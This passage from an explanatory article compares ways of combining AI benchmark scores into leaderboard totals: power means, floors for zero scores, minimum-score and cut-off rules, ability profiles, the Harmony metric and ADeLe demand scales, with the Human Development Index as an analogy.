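| −10 | | 33.5 | 177,147 |
| −∞ | Lowest score | 30.0 | No number is enough |

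(Huang and colleagues use the same three scores as an example in *ATLAS* but print 50.6 for the harmonic mean, which must be a slip.)

These rates hold for very small changes. A full point lost on the weak test takes slightly more to offset, because the rate gets worse as the score falls. Under the harmonic mean, offsetting a drop from 30 to 29 would take 10.4 points on one strong test, but a score of 90 can rise by only ten. The model could still make up the loss by gaining about five points on each of the two strong tests.

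Negative exponents also limit how far strengths can raise the mean. A harmonic mean cannot exceed the lowest score multiplied by the number of tests, so a model with a 5 on one of three tests can't get above 15, while perfect scores on the other two would give it a geometric mean of 37. This limit rises with the number of tests, so on a large suite even the harmonic mean lets strengths offset a good deal of weakness. For example, a model with nine perfect scores and a 30 has an arithmetic mean of 93, a geometric mean of 89 and a harmonic mean of 81.

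### Choosing an exponent

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairly principled argument for the geometric mean. Its score combines four signals about whether a model's written reasoning supports its answer. A 1% rise in any one signal must always raise the total by the same percentage, whatever the other signals are, and only a weighted geometric mean does this. The total must also be zero when any signal is zero. With an arithmetic mean, three signals at 0.9 and one at zero would still give 0.68.

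The argument is only as strong as the case for the requirement. Someone with 1,000 separate tasks cares about the gain in points rather than the percentage gain, because a rise from 10 to 11 means the same number of extra tasks completed as a rise from 90 to 91.

The geometric mean also keeps the ranking the same when all the results on one test are multiplied by a constant, because every model's total changes by the same factor. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses it for this reason to combine the energy that models consume on seven benchmarks. Doubling the number of questions in one benchmark roughly doubles every model's energy use on it, so the ranking stays the same. In a plain sum, the longest benchmark would count for more.

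This still leaves the problem of where to put zero on each test. Suppose one model scores 56 on a two-choice test and 80 on an open-ended one, and a rival scores 65 and 60. The first model has the higher geometric mean, 67 to 62. If the two-choice scores are rescaled so that chance counts as zero, they become 12 and 30, and the rival's geometric mean is higher, 42 to 31. The arithmetic mean keeps the first model ahead both times. Stricter means depend on ratios between scores, so a serious weakness looks mild when 50 of the 56 points are expected from guessing.

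Rescaling therefore matters more for a stricter mean than for a plain one. Standard scores don't work, because half of them are usually negative and the geometric and harmonic means need positive numbers.

### When the hardest test takes over

A stricter mean gives extra weight to low scores, whether the model is weak, the test is hard for everyone, or the marking is faulty.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind benchmark of 23 reasoning tasks, ranked models by the harmonic mean of their task scores. The best general-purpose model had a harmonic mean of 9.8% and a plain accuracy of 23.9%. For the best model specialised for reasoning, the figures were 44.8% and 54.2%. The general-purpose model's harmonic mean was less than half its plain accuracy because it did very badly on some tasks, which plain accuracy alone would not reveal.

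The harmonic mean can also magnify a marking problem. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reports results for five open models on the same benchmark. GPT-OSS 20B had higher plain accuracy than a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (19.1% against 17.2%) but a lower harmonic mean (4.0% against 5.5%). The scoring program failed to find a final answer in 58% of GPT-OSS's responses, compared with 35% of DeepSeek's. A model that reasons well but often runs on without giving a clear answer will look much worse under this rule than one that reasons poorly in the right format. That is fair for some users, who can't use a response if they can't find the answer in it, but the score isn't a measure of reasoning.

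In *PRISM-VLM*, the benchmark of small image-and-text models, a model's total can depend heavily on how one weak score is defined. The total is the harmonic mean of seven scores, so each score's influence is proportional to one over its square. Gemma-3-4B kept to its correct answers under user pressure only 1.1% of the time. Its official total is 6.5, whereas the arithmetic mean of its scores is about 38.

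The original test counted any change of answer as giving in, even after a mild request to reconsider. The researchers then tried a narrower definition, which counted only cases where the model adopted a specific wrong answer that the user had suggested. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 8% to 78%, and Gemma-3-4B's from 1% to 88%. The narrower scores are probably too high, because a model that gave in early never saw the suggestion. By a new calculation from the published scores, the change would raise Haiku's arithmetic mean from 55 to 65 and nearly double its harmonic mean, from 31 to 61.

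Chance errors grow in the same way. If the scores of 90, 90 and 30 each had a standard error of 2 points, the arithmetic mean would have a standard error of 1.2 and the harmonic mean 2.2. Nearly all of the harmonic mean's error would come from the weak test. In *ATLAS*, Huang and colleagues carry the uncertainty of each score through to the final harmonic mean, as anyone who publishes a stricter mean should.

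### Measuring coherence with many exponents

Rather than choose one exponent, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* averages over many. It plots a model's power mean for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the curve:

coherence score = ½ × area under M_p from p = −1 to p = 1

An even model has a flat curve and keeps its score. An uneven one has a curve that drops steeply to the left. The paper applies this to the ten domain scores behind the AGI Score of Hendrycks and colleagues, which is a plain average. (It has GPT-5 at 58 rather than 57, because it counts working memory as five points out of ten instead of four.)

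| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5's score falls from 58 to 24 and GPT-4's from 27 to 7. The paper argues that these lower scores describe the models better because general intelligence requires some competence in every essential ability. It finds the arithmetic mean too lenient and the harmonic mean too harsh, since the harmonic mean gives both models zero despite their obvious differences.

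As supporting evidence, the paper notes that GPT-5's 24 is closer than 58 to the roughly 10% and 18% that versions of the model got on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles. GPT-4's 7 is likewise close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak support, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another, and harder or easier puzzles would have given scores close to a different number. BIG-Bench Extra Hard also uses a harmonic mean, so GPT-4's 6% partly reflects the same kind of penalty for low scores.

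Averaging over exponents still requires a choice, because someone has to pick the range. A range of 0 to 1 would give higher scores than −1 to 1, and a range of −3 to 1 would give lower ones.

The level at which the rule applies also matters, because each domain score is itself a weighted average. GPT-5's 60 for hearing and sound combines 100 on speech recognition and 67 on voice with zeros on phonetics, rhythm and musical judgement. The paper calculates that a weighted geometric mean of these would be 1.4, and therefore calls even the coherence score of 24 an upper bound. But dividing speech recognition further, by accent or background noise, could reveal new weaknesses, so this argument has no natural stopping point.

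### Seventeen benchmarks without a zero

The paper also tests the measure on 17 benchmarks from Google's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, covering science, coding, vision, long documents and other skills. Gemini 3 Pro came first, with a coherence score of 67. The means below are new calculations from the paper's 17 scores for each model. The last column leaves out MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems.

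| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Harmonic mean without Apex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 67.3 | 61.0 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 39.7 | 10.8 | 27.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 42.3 | 16.8 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 36.2 | 6.7 | 29.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro's lead grows from 14 points under the arithmetic mean to 44 under the harmonic mean. Much of the increase comes from Apex, where it scored 23.4 and the others scored between 0.5 and 1.6. If GPT-5.1 had scored 1.6 there instead of 1.0, its arithmetic mean would have risen by 0.04 points and its harmonic mean by 3.4. Few people would give that much credit for such a small gain on such hard problems.

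The swap between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a better basis. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding things on a computer screen, GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 and Claude scored 36.2. That gap would matter to anyone who wants a model to operate a computer. The arithmetic mean still ranks GPT-5.1 higher, but the harmonic mean puts Claude ahead with or without Apex.

### The price of a zero

The geometric mean of any set of scores that includes a zero is zero. GPT-5 scores zero for long-term memory storage, yet the paper gives it a geometric mean of 16 because the formula replaces every zero with a small positive number, called a floor. The paper sets the floor at 10⁻⁶ and describes it as a stability constant.

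That constant does much more than stabilise the calculation. The figures below are also new calculations from the paper's ten domain scores for each model.

| Floor, as a percentage score | GPT-5, geometric mean | GPT-5, coherence score | GPT-4, coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (the printed results) | 16 | 24 | 7 |
| 1% | 39 | 36 | 12 |

Raising the floor from a ten-thousandth of a percent to 1% more than doubles GPT-5's geometric mean and raises its coherence score by half. Yet the two floors are hard to distinguish on a memory test, since with 100 questions they differ by one right answer. The paper suggests that the floor can also represent the smallest competence a test can detect, and on that reading 1% would be more reasonable than the lower figure.

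The scale of the floor is unclear. The paper's formula uses scores from 0 to 100, but GPT-5's printed geometric mean of 16 is right only if the floor of 10⁻⁶ applies to scores from 0 to 1. On the 0-to-100 scale, the same floor would give 10.

The floor also determines how much a model's score rises when it first shows an ability. With the floor the paper uses, raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 1% would add 23 points to its geometric mean, while raising it from 1% to 30% would add only another 16. The paper illustrates the reward for fixing a bottleneck with a hypothetical future model that scores 30% on memory, but more than half of that gain would come from the first percentage point.

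Other projects have handled zeros differently. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), which compares AI agents and the software around them, any zero makes the geometric index zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI, sets a floor of 10⁻⁹ on a scale from 0 to 1 and calls the effect on other scores negligible. That is true for organisations without a zero, but an organisation with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 gets 0.0009. With a floor of 0.01, it would get 0.20.

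Kazemi and colleagues add one percentage point to every accuracy before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose a model scores 50 on 22 of their 23 tasks and zero on the other. Adding one point to each score gives a harmonic mean of 16, while adding a tenth of a point gives 2.

Any way of handling a zero depends on a judgment about what the zero means. If it means that the model is useless, a total of zero is correct and no floor is needed. If it means only that the model had no successes on the test, whoever runs the leaderboard should choose a floor based on what the test can detect, state it, and also show the ranking with a higher and a lower floor.

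### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) changed the formula for its Human Development Index in 2010. The index compares countries by combining life expectancy, schooling and income, each rescaled to run from zero to one. According to *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018), the old index was the arithmetic mean of the three, and the new one is their geometric mean. The aim was to stop a country from fully offsetting, for example, poor health with high income.

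The economist Martin Ravallion objected to how this changed the exchange rates. In *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?*, he compared Zimbabwe, which had the lowest score at 0.14, with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the next lowest at 0.24. To catch up through longer lives alone, Zimbabwe would have needed to raise its life expectancy from 47 years to 154. To catch up through schooling alone, it would have needed 41 years of schooling instead of about eight. But an income of $240 a person, about halfway between the two countries' actual incomes, would have been enough.

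A country that changes only one of three components must multiply it by 1.7³, or about five, to raise their geometric mean by a factor of 1.7. Multiplying a middling life-expectancy score by five is impossible. Zimbabwe's income was just above the level the index counts as zero, so its income score was tiny, and multiplying that score by five took very little money.

Economists call the rate at which one component can replace another the marginal rate of substitution. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* defines it for this index as the extra income that offsets the loss of one year of life expectancy, and notes that the UNDP's reports had never discussed it explicitly. Critics had already complained that the old index seemed to put a low value on longevity in poor countries, and the column finds that the 2010 changes lowered that value further. The geometric mean is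 only part of the cause, because the index also uses the logarithm of income, which makes an extra dollar count for more in a poor country under either formula. The change of mean also lowered overall scores. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), from New York University's Development Research Institute, applied both formulas to the same data and found that the new one substantially cut the scores of countries that already scored low, a disproportionate share of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

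Ravallion (2010), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, adds that a poor country whose health system collapsed could still improve its index with only slight economic growth. The UNDP had spent years arguing that growth was not enough, yet its new formula would in effect reward Zimbabwe for pursuing growth and neglecting health. Ravallion argues that other formulas would have limited offsetting without such extreme tradeoff rates, and he did not want to return to the arithmetic mean.

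Later economists disagree about the criticism. Anand calls it compelling. Fleurbaey (2019), in *On Human Development Indicators*, argues that balanced development matters for people and societies, and so defends some complementarity, meaning that health is worth more alongside decent income and education. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that the indices Ravallion prefers have more sensible exchange rates, but that the official index produces more sensible rankings. The UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025) still define the index as a geometric mean.

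A leaderboard that uses a geometric mean has the same problem. If a model scores near zero on one test, improving on the others can barely raise its average, while a trivial gain on the weak test can move it past several rivals. How much this matters depends on what the score is used for. An extra year of life is worth having at any income, so it is hard to defend a rule that gives it almost no weight in the poorest countries. A better coding score may be worth little to someone whose every job fails at another step, but it keeps its full value for someone whose coding tasks don't depend on that step.

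### Lowest scores and bad luck

The lowest-score rule needs no floor or exponent, and it is easy to explain, since the model did at least this well on everything. It would be a good guarantee for a cautious user if the scores were exact and on the same scale. But measured scores are not exact, and the lowest of several is more likely than the others to be low through bad luck.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on every test, and each test has 100 questions. Each score then has a standard error of 4 points. The scores will vary around 80%, and the minimum-score rule always uses the lowest. With independent errors, the expected lowest score is roughly as follows.

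| Number of tests | 100 questions each | 1,000 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 5 | 75.3 | 78.5 |
| 10 | 73.8 | 78.1 |
| 20 | 72.5 | 77.6 |
| 50 | 71.0 | 77.2 |

On ten tests of 100 questions each, a model that is equally good at all of them can still score as low as 74 on one by chance, which looks like a weakness. Adding tests tends to push the lowest score down further, whereas it makes an average more precise. Lowest scores are therefore comparable only between models that took the same tests, and a drop in the lowest score as tests are added doesn't show that a model has become worse.

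This can also put the wrong model first. Suppose a rival has a true accuracy of 90% on nine of the ten tests and 76% on the other, four points below the even model's true lowest score. Only that one test is likely to produce the rival's minimum, so the rival's expected lowest score is about 76, two points above the even model's 74. Ranking by minimum score would therefore put the rival first more often than not, even though the rule is meant to favour the model without a weak spot.

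Adding more questions is the best remedy, as the last column shows. A leaderboard keeper could also average the two or three lowest scores, so that the result depends less on one unlucky test. Shukla and colleagues combine the minimum with a geometric mean when they judge the steps of a mathematical argument, so that one fatal step lowers the score heavily but doesn't fully determine it. They avoid the plain minimum for their final score because one badly calibrated component could decide it.

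The rule is also awkward for developers. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* calls it too sparse to be practical, since the total changes only when the weakest result does. Model B from the first example scores 80, 80, 80 and 78. Raising the 78 to 80 would add two points, but after that the total would rise only if all four scores did.

Ranking by lowest score also depends on comparable scales more than any other rule does. Every model on HELM Long Context scored low on summarisation, so ranking by lowest score mostly ranked them by summarisation.

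### Required minimums

A required minimum checks only whether each of a model's results is good enough, while the lowest-score rule measures how good the weakest result is. Once a model has met the minimum on every test, extra points on its weakest test don't affect whether it passes, and the leaderboard's operator can rank the passing models by their average.

Chance is a problem here too. If a model has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests, its chance of passing all five is

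0.95⁵ = 0.77

so it fails nearly a quarter of the time. With ten tests it passes 60% of the time, and with twenty only 36%. A 95% chance on each test is not unusually low. On a test with 100 questions and a cut-off of 60, it is roughly what a model with a true accuracy of 67% would have. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 60% on all five tests meets the standard everywhere, and it would pass all five only about once in twenty attempts.

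If the results rise and fall together, the overall chance is higher, up to 95% when the model either passes all the tests or fails all of them. But random errors on separate sets of questions are mostly independent, so the lower figure is usually more accurate.

Researchers in educational testing have compared compensatory and conjunctive pass rules for decades, because schools and professional bodies have to decide whether one failed paper should fail a candidate. A conjunctive rule fails more candidates who deserve to pass, since each extra paper is another chance of an unlucky result, while a compensatory rule passes more candidates with a real gap. Which error is worse depends on the exam. A gap in dosage calculation matters more for a nursing licence than a gap in one first-year option does for a degree.

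Many universities use a mixture, requiring a certain average and setting a lower minimum for each individual mark. The table shows the approximate chance that each of three imaginary models would pass under the three kinds of rule. Each model takes five tests of 100 questions.

| True accuracies | Average of at least 60 | At least 60 on every test | Average of at least 60 and at least 50 on every test |
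|---|---|---|---|
| 67 on all five | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 80 on four, 55 on one | 100% | 18% | 87% |
| 80 on four, 40 on one | 100% | 0% | 3% |

The average passes every model, including the one with a severe weakness. The strict rule stops that model but also fails the even model a quarter of the time. The mixture stops the model with the severe weakness and nearly always passes the even one, but it also passes the model with a moderate weakness. The mixture is clearly the best of the three if a score of 55 is tolerable; otherwise its lower limit is too low.

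Exam boards also allow retakes, which reduce undeserved failures. With a second attempt at each paper, the 77% above rises to 99%. But retakes also help weak candidates pass. Under the strict rule, the model with a true 55 on one test would have an 18% chance of passing on its first attempt and an 87% chance of passing within ten, if each attempt used new questions. A leaderboard with required minimums must therefore limit how often a developer can submit the same model.

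The usefulness of minimum scores depends on the cut-offs, and one cut-off rarely suits every test in a suite. A score of 60% is only slightly better than guessing on a two-choice test, may be beyond most models on a test of research-level physics, and excludes no models on a saturated test. Rescaling scores against chance fixes the first problem, but it doesn't show where to set the cut-off for physics.

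In professional exams, a panel of experts often estimates what share of barely qualified candidates would answer each question correctly, and the sum of those estimates becomes the cut-off. A leaderboard could do the same where a test resembles a real job, or it could base the cut-off on the error rate that users can tolerate. For a general leaderboard with thousands of readers, nobody may be able to name such a rate. The cut-off is then an arbitrary round number, but it still has large consequences. If it is 60, a model scoring 59 fails and one scoring 61 passes, though the test isn't precise enough to distinguish them, while models scoring 61 and 95 count as equally good.

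Longer tests reduce both kinds of error without moving the cut-off. If each test had 250 questions instead of 100, the model with a true accuracy of 67% on every test would pass the strict rule about 96% of the time, up from 75%. The model whose true accuracy is 55% on one test would pass about 6% of the time, down from 18%.

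## What does a profile show that a total cannot?

A profile reports a model's results for each benchmark or ability, without a total, which leaves more of the decision to the reader. With a power mean or a required minimum, whoever runs the leaderboard has to choose the exponent or the cut-off for every reader.

In early November 2026, Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, scored 26.0 in total on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Raschka splits the results into the index's four equally weighted categories.

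| | Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 40.6 | 18.9 | 13.0 | 31.7 | 26.0 |

An imaginary model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total as Mistral Large 4. A programmer should prefer the imaginary model, and someone who mainly wants help with business projects should prefer Mistral Large 4.

Comparing two models within one category is safer than comparing the four category scores with each other. Most of the knowledge-work score comes from an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis puts on a 100-point scale by subtracting 500 and dividing by 20. A rating of 1,000 therefore counts as 25, and a different conversion would change Mistral Large 4's 40.6 even if its work stayed the same. So the profile doesn't show that the model is three times as good at knowledge work as at science.

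Each category is also an average. Coding is 60% FrontierCode and 40% Terminal-Bench 4.0, so a score of 18.9 could mean 18.9 on both, or 31.5 on the first and zero on the second. The general category mixes more varied skills, with 40% for recalling facts, 40% for hard academic questions, and 20% for not making facts up. A model that declined every question would get 20 points for never inventing a fact. A reader who cares about one of these skills needs the separate test scores.

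Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues argued in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023) that developers should break results down by the features of the questions and publish the result for every question. Several of them later worked on the ability scales described below.

### Two models with nearly the same total

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview were one point apart on version 4.0 of the index. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, gives some of the results behind the totals.

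| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 49 | 48 |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 43% | 54% |
| Hallucination rate | 58% | 88% |
| Research-level physics problems solved | 4.6% | 9.1% |

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either got wrong or declined, admitting that it didn't know. Out of 100 factual questions, Opus therefore gets about 43 right and 33 wrong and declines 24. Gemini gets about 54 right and 40 wrong and declines 6.

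Someone who checks every answer anyway should prefer Gemini for this kind of question, because it gives more correct ones. Opus's hallucination rate is 30 points lower, but that doesn't make it the better choice for someone who can't check. When either model gives an answer, that answer is wrong about 43% of the time. Opus comes out ahead only if a wrong answer does at least about 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good, and in that case both models do more harm than good. A user in that position should look the facts up elsewhere. Even a single score in a profile can therefore mislead a reader who doesn't know how it was calculated.

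### When is one model simply better?

One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on every test and higher on at least one. The dominant model has no weakness relative to the other, so any average with positive weights will rank it higher. Comparing the two doesn't require deciding how many points on one test make up for a point lost on another. GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 on the ten domains of the AGI Score.

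Most comparisons aren't so clear. The table adds two models, T and U, to Models A and B from the first example.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96 | 95 | 94 | 35 | U |
| Model B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 78 | T |
| Model T | 78 | 76 | 75 | 60 | None |
| Model U | 95 | 90 | 94 | 30 | None |

Only two of the six pairs have a clear winner. The other four depend on how much the fourth test matters. Dominance still helps with a shortlist, because a user can drop T and U without choosing weights, unless those two are cheaper or faster. The choice between A and B then depends on how much the user values the fourth skill.

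Dominance becomes rarer as a suite grows. If a stronger model has a 90% chance of beating a weaker one on each test, and the results are independent, it wins every test 66% of the time in a suite of four, 39% in a suite of nine and 15% in a suite of 18. Chance errors alone can therefore hide real dominance. No model can dominate another that leads outright on even one test, so dominance could not rule out any of the six models that led at least one test in version 5 of the Intelligence Index.

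### Uneven results within one benchmark

A table of benchmark scores can still hide weaknesses within each benchmark. *The Flaw of Averages* gives the example of ARC-Easy, a school science test with so many biology questions that they overshadow physics, chemistry and geography. A model that is good at biology can therefore outscore one that is better in the other subjects.

The paper's measure, called Harmony, runs from 0 to 1 and is meant to show how evenly a model's accuracy is spread over a benchmark. A program first sorts the questions into between 2 and 20 groups, putting two questions together if the model distributes its probabilities over possible answers in a similar way. If group i contains a share w_i of the questions and the model's accuracy on it is a_i, then

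K_i = exp(−((a_i − μ) / b)²)

p_i = w_i K_i / (w₁K₁ + … + w_k K_k)

Harmony = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_k ln p_k) / ln k

where μ is the overall accuracy, k is the number of groups and b depends on the typical spread of the group accuracies. K_i is close to 1 for a group near the overall accuracy and close to 0 for one far from it. The last line is an entropy, which is highest when all the p_i are equal. A benchmark therefore gets a low value if a few groups contain most of the questions or if some groups are much further from the overall accuracy than others.

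Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi calculated Harmony for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They then removed near-duplicate questions, cutting between 5% and 50% of each benchmark, with the largest cuts where Harmony was lowest. Accuracy stayed about the same on the benchmarks with high Harmony but changed significantly on those with low Harmony. This suggests that uneven benchmarks give less dependable scores, though the comparison isn't quite fair, because those benchmarks also lost more of their questions.

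Larger models had more even results in the Gemma and OLMo families but less even results in the Qwen and Llama families. As two OLMo models trained further, Harmony dipped and then rose steadily, while overall accuracy hardly changed. A leaderboard with only accuracy scores would not have shown the change in Harmony.

The formula has a flaw, however. The values below are new calculations for a benchmark with four groups of equal size.

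| Accuracy on the four groups | Overall accuracy | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, 80, 78 | 79.5 | 0.99 |
| 96, 95, 94, 35 | 80.0 | 0.00 |
| 90, 90, 50, 50 | 70.0 | 1.00 |

Harmony separates the first two models well. But the third gets a perfect 1.00 despite a 40-point gap, because all four groups are equally far from the overall accuracy. The paper's example of a misleading average, 90% in microbiology and 50% in plant biology, would also get 1.00 if the two topics had the same number of questions. The groups also depend on the model, so Harmony can't show that two models are weak on the same topic. It is more useful for auditing a benchmark than for comparing models, and leaderboard readers would learn more from accuracy on each topic.

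### Profiles on ability scales

Test scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Seventy per cent on one reasoning test may reflect less ability than 50% on a harder one. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) try to separate a model's ability from the difficulty of its tests, using a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels).

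The method starts by rating each question on 18 scales. A written guide for each scale explains what questions require at each level, from 0 to 5 or above, with three examples per level. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two record how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person to answer. As a rule of thumb, each level should be within reach of about a tenth as many people as the level below. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning with numbers.

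OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings. To check them, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the researchers averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. These researchers had helped develop the method, so outsiders reading the same guides might agree less.

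Next, the researchers run a model on the questions and plot its success rate against the level of each demand. When they plot level 3 of natural science, for example, they leave out any question that rates above 3 on another scale, so that other demands are less likely to cause a failure. They then fit the same kind of curve that Epoch's index uses, with the demand level as the difficulty. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

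An earlier version of the paper, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), shows the fit for Llama-3.1-405B in natural science. The model answered 62% of 3,785 questions correctly, and the fit to those answers gives an ability score of 4.3. Unlike accuracy, this score should not change with the mix of questions. If someone added hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability score.

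The abilities also help explain results that look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored as follows on four benchmarks that are all presented as tests of mathematical reasoning.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | What typical questions demand |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Little reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | More reasoning |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but more knowledge of science |
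| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning around levels 4 and 5 |

The average is 56%, which represents none of the four results well except perhaps the one on GPQA. The model's abilities in three kinds of reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5, well above what GSM8K requires and about level with what OlymMATH Hard requires. Its GPQA result reflects that benchmark's demand for scientific knowledge as well as reasoning.

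This kind of explanation is noncompensatory, meaning that a strength in one ability can't offset a weakness in another. In an example from the earlier paper, a model has ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its second ability is two levels too low, even though its third is three levels higher than needed.

The same ratings show that a benchmark's label may be wrong. For Zhou and colleagues, a good test of an ability should require that ability at a range of levels averaging at least 2, and should require little of any other ability. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation, but its results depended more on whether a model could find the relevant details in a long patient record. A profile built from benchmark scores under labels such as "reasoning"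 or "medicine" can therefore mislead even if every score is correct.

Setting the scales in advance can also capture abilities that a statistical search for common dimensions in the scores would miss. The ADeLe Team points out that such a search can't find an ability that every model in the group has, or that every model lacks, because the scores don't vary. Comparing the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, for instance, wouldn't reveal that both lack long-term memory storage.

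### How well do the scales predict success?

An ability profile is useful if it helps people predict what a model will get right. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, using the question's 18 demand levels and how easy the answer was to guess. They compared this program with a version of Llama trained on the text of the questions and with a simpler program that used the average meaning of the questions' words.

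The predictions were scored by AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right had received a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does a benchmark average, because it assigns the same probability to every question.

| What the program had to predict | Demand levels | Fine-tuned Llama | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
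| Tasks missing from its training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Benchmarks missing from its training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels were no better than the fine-tuned Llama at telling successes from failures, but training a predictor on them took four seconds on a laptop processor, while Llama took 300 hours on a graphics chip. They had an advantage on new benchmarks, and a larger one in calibration, or how realistic the predicted probabilities were. The demand-based probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average, and Llama's by 12. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by a secondary author of the paper, also calls the improvement in telling success from failure marginal and the improvement in calibration greater.

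Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure seems to be the AUROC on familiar tasks (0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama), which isn't the share of predictions that are right. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models. One reason for o1's lower score is that few questions were hard enough for it, and the method may have even more trouble with the much stronger models released since.

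The results are also more direct evidence for the question ratings than for the ability profiles, because the program learned from each model's past successes and failures and did not use the 18 ability scores. Six of the scales predicted almost as well as all 18, so someone who only wants predictions may not need the full profile, though the other scales might still help explain why a model fails.

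### What readers lose without a total

Averaging reduces chance error, and a profile loses that benefit. Some categories are also much noisier than others. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the science category of the Intelligence Index is based on 110 tasks and the general category on 4,000 questions. By a rough calculation, Mistral Large 4's science score of 13.0 has a standard error of up to 3 points, while its general score of 31.7 has a standard error of less than 1 point. GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Opus 5.5 by four points on Terminal-Bench-Science, or about three of the benchmark's 70 tasks. That lead could easily be due to chance, so on its own it is a weak reason to choose Astra for science.

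More numbers also mean more false alarms. Suppose two models are equally good at everything, and a reader flags any gap so large that chance would produce it only 5% of the time. The chance of flagging at least one gap is 37% over nine independent tests and 60% over 18, so a profile with many entries needs a stricter standard for each one. ADeLe's scale for understanding other minds had only about 300 questions, and Zhou and colleagues advise caution about those results.

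Somebody also has to choose a profile's categories, and sensible people choose differently. ADeLe has 18 scales and the AGI Score has ten domains. The OECD has published another set of AI capability scales, and the ADeLe Team notes that experts assign the levels on them without calculating them from test results. Splitting coding into three columns and leaving science as one would draw more attention to coding, even without a total.

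Many readers will calculate a total even if the leaderboard doesn't give one. Mistral Large 4's four category scores average 26.05, almost exactly the official figure, although Raschka warns against using the profile to reconstruct it. The two can differ because Artificial Analysis freezes the Elo rating in its total while the published rating keeps changing. If a leaderboard omits the total, readers may therefore just replace its stated weights with their own, most likely equal weights for every column.

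Profiles often appear as radar charts, which plot each score along its own spoke and join the points into a shape. Readers tend to assume that a bigger shape means a better model, so the area can act as a total that nobody intended. The area also depends on which scores are next to each other, a problem that plain bar charts avoid. With the categories in the order of the first table, Mistral Large 4's shape is 18% larger than it would be if science and general were swapped.

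### Showing the total and the profile together

Most of these problems are easier to manage if a leaderboard publishes both a total and a profile. Readers can use the total to shorten a long list of models, and the profile to choose from those that remain. Artificial Analysis' page *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)* already shows the overall index with the separate test results and an index for finance and accounting. Artificial Analysis also tells readers that particular tests may matter more than the total for some uses.

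A more compact format would show the total with the lowest category and a margin of error. For Mistral Large 4, that might be "26 overall, lowest in science at 13, give or take 3". Readers would see a possible weakness without having to study nine columns, and unlike a required minimum, this format doesn't exclude the model.

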